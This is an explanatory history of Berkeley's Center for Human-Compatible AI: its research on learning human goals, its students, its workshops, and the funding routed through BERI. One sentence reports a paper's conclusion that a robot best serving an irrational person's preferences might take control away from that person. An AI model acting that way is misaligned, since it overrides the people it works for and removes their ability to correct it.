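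Scientists usually reject silly explanations like these by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But each silly explanation only adds a few instructions to that program, so it is among the shortest available. Even the true explanation has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which the goals are reversed and the planner reverses them back.

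They proved this for any programming language that can express those few instructions briefly. They argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures.

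More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation. The machine also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People presumably share some of these, since they manage to understand one another. CHAI's formulas for human error are also normative assumptions, so the theorem does not refute the centre's methods, but it does mean that their success depends on assumptions that cannot be checked by watching people. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of the field, is hopeful about machines that keep updating their beliefs about human values, but only if everything is specified correctly, which it calls "a big if".

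The paper also draws the uncomfortable conclusion that, since a good robot sometimes disobeys, one that best served an irrational person's preferences might take control away from that person altogether.

### Mistaken beliefs about the world

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act almost optimally given what they believe about how the world works. For example, a driver who skids on ice did not want to skid, but mistook the road for a dry one and steered accordingly.

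Their method begins with tasks whose goals the machine already knows. The machine applies the Boltzmann model of human choice, but calculates the value of each action using the physics the person might believe in instead of the real physics. It then searches for the beliefs that make the person's actions most likely. A single task isn't enough, since someone who believed that every button led to the goal might press anything. Several tasks with different goals rule out most such explanations. The machine can then use the inferred beliefs to work out the person's goals on new tasks.

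In a simulated grid where the user confused the direction buttons, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards, but the new method recovered accurate ones. Another method, which tried to learn rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the new method, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with an assistant's help, in varying order. The players tended to crash as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that their actions suited a slower version of the game. The assistant used that slower version to work out where a player expected the craft to go next, then fired whichever thruster would actually take it there.

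With help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that mistaken beliefs explain some human errors. But the study tested help with steering, and the team tested goal learning only in simulation. The method also avoids the impossibility result only by assuming that people's goals on the first set of tasks are known, which is easy to arrange in a game with flags but much harder in a kitchen.

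### From one person to a society

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, drew on decades of research into why contracts always have gaps. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas. People who draft contracts can't foresee everything, can't describe everything a court would need to check, and have better uses for their time than trying. Reward designers have the same limits, so the paper concludes that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

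Economists argue that teachers paid by test scores will neglect whatever the tests miss, so a flat salary may work better. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car may need to weaken its reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that a cruder reward for courtesy still has some effect.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield based their paper's main argument on the example of a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot with the same contract knocks it over. Giving the robot a rule about vases wouldn't be enough, since the right action depends on the circumstances. The boxes might hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to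 predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions. They offered no algorithm or experiment. Their proposal also applies whatever the community's norms are, which is a problem where the norms are cruel.

A machine that learns norms by watching people will find many that seem to have no purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers, and they mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. The paper calls a rule "silly" if breaking it does no direct material harm to anyone else, however much the rule means to the people who follow it.

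The authors argue that silly rules show whether people still enforce rules in general. In their model, agents meet in pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander, and a third party breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. With an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander punishes and loses 1 otherwise. With a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing but still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a little each time to show that they are punishers. Apart from this small loss, staying in the group is worthwhile if more than half its members punish.

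Suppose 60% of a group's members punish rule-breakers. An agent with long experience, equivalent to having met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, barely changes its estimate after meeting one more non-punisher. If a shock reduces that experience to the equivalent of 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, the estimate is still 60%, but meeting one more non-punisher lowers it to 1.2 / 3, or 40%. The agent may then leave a good group. Silly rules give it extra low-stakes meetings in which to correct the mistake.

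The simulations, with 1,000 groups of 100 agents, supported this when signalling was only a small burden. After such a shock, about 75% of the groups where 90% of interactions concerned silly rules survived to the end, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members. In stable groups whose members already knew the share, silly rules were only a burden.

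The practical lesson is that a machine should learn which rules are silly, expect them to differ from place to place, and give them up first when it can't follow every rule. The authors also worried that large numbers of machines ignoring silly rules might deprive people of useful information, but left the question open. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

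Both ideas now appear in work on language models. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes clear rules from judgement and warns that rules can't anticipate every situation. The contracts paper uses much the same reasoning. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a test of whether language models can learn 48 silly norms, such as writing more than 400 words, purely from a community's reactions. Because the norms are new and arbitrary, a model that follows them must have learned them during the test. Machines that learn goals from behaviour still need assumptions about how people act, as the Minecraft assistant did.

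### A reviewer's verdict

In December 2018, a reviewer who compared AI safety groups for potential donors mostly liked these papers. The reviewer thought the method of asking designers questions was very clever but wanted more examples. They were pleased with the work on mistaken beliefs, but noted that there may be no tasks on which human goals are truly known. They called the impossibility paper, which they credited to Oxford, "excellent", though they thought its basic point was quite trivial.

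The reviewer had more doubts about the papers on society. The reviewer thought AI safety researchers already knew most of the lessons from contract theory, and suspected that giving a machine common sense about norms would be as hard as the whole problem of making AI safe. The reviewer also asked whether machines that could tell silly rules from important ones would undermine the signal that silly rules provide. That would happen if the machines stopped following the silly rules, but a machine can recognise that a rule such as a dress code is arbitrary and still follow it.

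The reviewer also noted that some of CHAI's work had little to do with long-term risk, and considered that work generally less important. One example was a paper showing that outsiders can copy a model more easily if its decisions come with explanations. The reviewer cared little about the paper's stated subject, accountability, but thought the finding might help machines learn human preferences. A machine that can ask people only a limited number of questions might learn more by asking what would change their minds than by asking what they would do.

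## Students, BERI, workshops and money

### Students and staff

PhD students led much of the research behind these papers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the papers on assistance games and the off switch, came to Berkeley after a master's degree at MIT. Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell advised him jointly, according to CHAI's *Spotlights* page of student profiles. Smitha Milli, who led the work on obedience, built and ran CHAI's website before starting a PhD. Rohin Shah was studying programming language theory with Ras Bodik before he joined CHAI in autumn 2017 and switched to AI safety.

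Adam Gleave, a PhD student from 2017 to 2023, worked on how to specify rewards, and Daniel Filan also studied inverse reinforcement learning. According to CHAI's *News* for July 2018, Gleave, Filan and Shah all presented at a workshop on goals in reinforcement learning. Gleave and Shah presented the method of asking designers questions. Gleave also presented a way to learn goals across several tasks, and Filan presented a version of inverse reinforcement learning for people who plan in stages.

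The staff was small. Rosie Campbell left the BBC's research department in October 2017 to become assistant director. The research scientist Andrew Critch was a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and then at MIRI. Karthika Mohan, who had studied causal inference under Judea Pearl, came as a postdoc in 2017 and stayed until 2021.

Students had advisers, weekly seminars and the chance to take or help teach courses on the centre's subject. In autumn 2018 Critch and Russell taught one called "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence". The students told Russell that informal benefits, such as mentoring one another and sharing a building with Berkeley's main AI lab, mattered more. By September 2020 the centre had roughly 25 PhD students and five staff.

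Several of the early students now run research groups. Hadfield-Menell went to MIT, where he leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group. Gleave founded FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. Jaime Fisac, who helped find the faster way to solve assistance games, spent a year at the self-driving car company Waymo and then set up a robotics lab at Princeton. Shah had accepted a job at DeepMind by September 2020. The information about Gleave comes from CHAI's *Our People* page and may be out of date. In September 2026, the page still listed the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

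It is hard to say how much CHAI contributed to this success. Hadfield-Menell had started his PhD before the centre opened. Dorsa Sadigh, now a Stanford professor and the most senior person on Russell's 2020 list of alumni, came from another Berkeley lab and finished in 2017. Fisac became interested through a course Russell taught in 2016, also before the launch. Shah is the clearest case of someone who changed fields to join, as the centre's main funder had hoped people would.

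### How BERI helped

CHAI got some of the help its researchers needed with websites, rooms and code from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). In 2017 BERI had a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. When a researcher asked for help, they and BERI discussed whether BERI could do the task. The director, with help from BERI's advisers, then vetted the task for its likely impact and for "replaceability", which roughly means whether somebody else would do it anyway.

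If the director agreed, BERI tried out a contractor on a small project, usually for two months, before offering anything bigger. It budgeted for several trials per role because it expected to try a few people before finding one who was capable, reliable and good at communicating.

BERI helped CHAI in two early cases. CHAI arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff were not available. BERI hired an event coordinator, and a Berkeley administrator said afterwards that the coordinator had been extremely helpful because "she was able to be there when nobody else could be". BERI also lent CHAI a web developer, who took over the website from Milli and often made changes on the day someone asked for them, while CHAI was still trying to hire its own web contractor through the university.

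Open Philanthropy explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI thought its small size let it test several people with little paperwork and make financial decisions quickly, and it had few restrictions on what it could pay for. Neither organization named a specific Berkeley rule that prevented this kind of spending, so the case is based on general impressions and incidents like the workshop.

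BERI's other argument, about careers, is probably better. Somebody has to turn theoretical algorithms into software that other people can use, and reproduce old results so that CHAI can build on them. Universities reward papers, so a young academic gets little credit for this work, but a contractor who wants a job in industry can show the software to an employer.

In July 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI for the next year and a half, with $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. The contractor money was to go first to a machine learning engineer, then to people such as an event coordinator, a typesetter, a Python programmer and an illustrator. One planned project was software for an AI virtual assistant. The grant did not cover another $245,810 of work that BERI had proposed for CHAI or other researchers.

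Core operations took about 40% of the grant. This seemingly high share covered core staff who handled the hiring, payroll and legal compliance that a university would otherwise have done, and BERI hoped to spread that cost over other clients. BERI was also starting with only about $50,000 available, including a $5,000 loan.

### Did the help make a difference?

The only evidence BERI published in 2017 was three testimonials. Two came from people who had used its services, the Berkeley administrator and Milli. Milli, whose account was more informative, said that handing over the website left more attention for learning about AI safety. The third came from a research director at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who only hoped that Oxford might benefit later.

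BERI planned to collect better evidence by recording every request, its reasons for accepting or refusing, the hours its contractors worked, how satisfied researchers were, and perhaps how many hours it had saved them. It would show these records to funders in confidence but not post them on its website. So outsiders can't compare the hours saved with the money spent, or see how often BERI refused CHAI's requests.

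Open Philanthropy paid for more of BERI's work with CHAI in 2019 and 2022, by which time it could have asked the researchers whether they found the help useful. The renewed funding is some evidence that they did, but people rarely complain about free help, and their satisfaction wouldn't show that the research improved. *BERI is Hiring*, a later job advertisement by BERI's deputy director, makes a stronger claim. It mentions "numerous examples of projects that wouldn't have happened" without BERI, but doesn't name any.

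The missing records matter more because Critch, who decided whether CHAI deserved help, had good reasons to favor it. He created BERI and vetted CHAI's requests as BERI's executive director. He had also helped to launch CHAI, and he was on its staff from March 2018.

None of this was secret. Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), which describes a start-up grant to BERI, names Critch as BERI's creator, and the fund's manager cited knowing him personally as a reason for the grant. Critch had asked for $50,000. The manager granted all $14,838 in the fund, found the rest elsewhere, and planned to check on the results in a year or two. MIRI's March 2018 newsletter, which Timelines quotes, announced Critch's new job and mentioned that he had helped launch both organisations.

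The documents for the larger grant disclosed less. In its proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI described its director, Critch, only as a full-time AI safety researcher who wanted to spend at most a day a week on BERI. The proposal linked to a page about BERI's team but did not name him or mention his work for CHAI, and Open Philanthropy's public page about the grant doesn't mention him either. Open Philanthropy may well have known about the overlap, since the field was tiny. Critch was also a volunteer at BERI, so he had no salary there to protect. Still, a sentence about the overlap would have been easy to add, and someone who read only the grant page would not learn of it.

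Critch had thought about this kind of problem in general. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, he wrote in 2017 about acting in a way that deserves the trust people place in an institution, and applied the idea to BERI's growth that October. By then BERI was making its own grants, and in December the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million for them. The following month BERI set up a separate body to oversee its grantmaking more closely. The grants were distinct from the services BERI provided to CHAI.

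### Workshops, interns and a newsletter

CHAI held its first annual workshop on 5 and 6 May 2017 and scheduled the next for 28 and 29 April 2018. The workshops shared the centre's purpose. The organisers chose guests mostly on past attendees' recommendations and added some newcomers each year. About 30 people attended in 2017 and 50 in 2018. Attendance rose to 90 in 2019 and to 150 in 2020, when the workshop moved online because of the pandemic.

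A little over half of the attendees at the 2020 workshop told CHAI that it had led them to make significant changes to their work. That share is impressive if accurate, but the attendees had just enjoyed the workshop and were reporting its effects to their hosts. Most of them also already cared about the risks from advanced AI, which limits what the figure can show about persuasion. A change to their work might mean choosing a better problem within the field.

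In August 2018, CHAI's interns attended a weekend workshop with research interns from MIRI on the conceptual foundations and open problems of AI safety. It was the second in a series on approaches to alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want. CHAI concentrated on machine learning and MIRI on more abstract mathematics, so the interns could hear about approaches their own supervisors did not use.

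The internships also trained the PhD students, who chose and supervised the interns. The students reported that this helped their research and their management skills. Interns could attend the same seminars as everyone else.

Shah's Alignment Newsletter probably reached more people than any of these events. It began as a series of emails within CHAI summarising new work on AI safety, and Shah opened it to the public as a weekly publication on 9 April 2018. Readers could learn what a new paper had done and what Shah thought of it without reading the paper. The newsletter also advertised jobs, including one at BERI for a machine learning engineer to work with CHAI.

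The reviewer who assessed AI safety groups for donors in December 2018 called the newsletter "amazingly detailed" and wondered how Shah kept up with it all. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, a Mandarin edition and a team of 12, who had summarised almost 1,500 papers. CHAI's claim to the credit is less clear, because the announcement left it uncertain whether the public newsletter was an official product of the centre or Shah's own project. Either way, CHAI did not use a journal's usual organisation to produce it. The newsletter mainly took the time of a student who had entered the field only the previous autumn.

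In October 2022, the National Science Foundation paid for a three-day workshop on provably safe AI in Berkeley, which 51 people attended. Russell describes it as CHAI's first government-funded workshop. The guests included specialists in programming languages, control theory and safety engineering, as well as people from health care, defence and law. Their task was to write a research agenda for AI systems that engineers can verify to be safe.

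### Where the money went

The same reviewer saw CHAI's detailed accounts at the end of 2018. The centre had budgeted around $3 million for 2019 and had enough money for about two years, counting grants promised but not yet paid. That is roughly $6 million, more than the whole launch grant, so other donors must have given a good deal. The budget also suggests that CHAI met the spending half of Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast, at least $2 million a year by August 2018, although a budget for 2019 can't prove what the centre spent in 2018.

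After the launch, Open Philanthropy supported the centre through these grants, some paid to the university and others to BERI:

| Date | Paid to | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers for one year, other support for two |
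| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Research and student training for five years |
| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

The 2019 grants are the best clue to what CHAI lacked at the time of the progress report. It had two years of money in hand, so it was hardly short of cash. But Open Philanthropy had talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support, so it paid BERI to hire engineers. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a larger November grant that continued this support. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records only $200,000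 over two years for students and postdocs. More than four fifths of the money the funder added that year went through BERI.

CHAI seems to have lacked engineers and a way to employ them from inside a university. This fits the research of the period, which had plenty of theorems and small simulations but few large systems. However, this inference rests on what one funder chose to pay for. The small sum for students in 2019 also doesn't mean the centre had all the students it wanted, since the launch grant was already supporting students.

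The next large grant did go to the university. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a total of about $12 million, as revised in April 2024. This was more than twice the launch grant, and it provided about $2.4 million a year for five years, ending around January 2026. In 2022 Open Philanthropy was also paying BERI to help set up the centre's own computing cluster, a sign that CHAI's experiments had outgrown its existing machines.

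The internship funding also grew. Open Philanthropy first recommended $500,000 over two years. According to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* in Longterm Wiki, an outside database, the amount rose to $1,050,000 in May 2025. By then, Open Philanthropy had committed about $21 million to CHAI and its work with BERI, including the launch grant, with about a sixth of the total going through BERI.

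BERI stopped depending on CHAI long ago. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 to find new collaborations, and according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Tallinn had given it more than $7 million by July 2022, about twice as much as Open Philanthropy. Critch no longer runs BERI. By his own account, he spends most of his time on a company called Encultured AI, about a day a week at CHAI, and half a day volunteering for projects that include BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given BERI more than $1.6 million by July 2022.

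In 2026 BERI's executive director, who posts online as elizabethcooper, counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. One is with Fisac's lab at Princeton, for which BERI was hiring a research assistant to work ten hours a week. BERI still employs Russell's assistant, who organises his travel and events and deals with the press.
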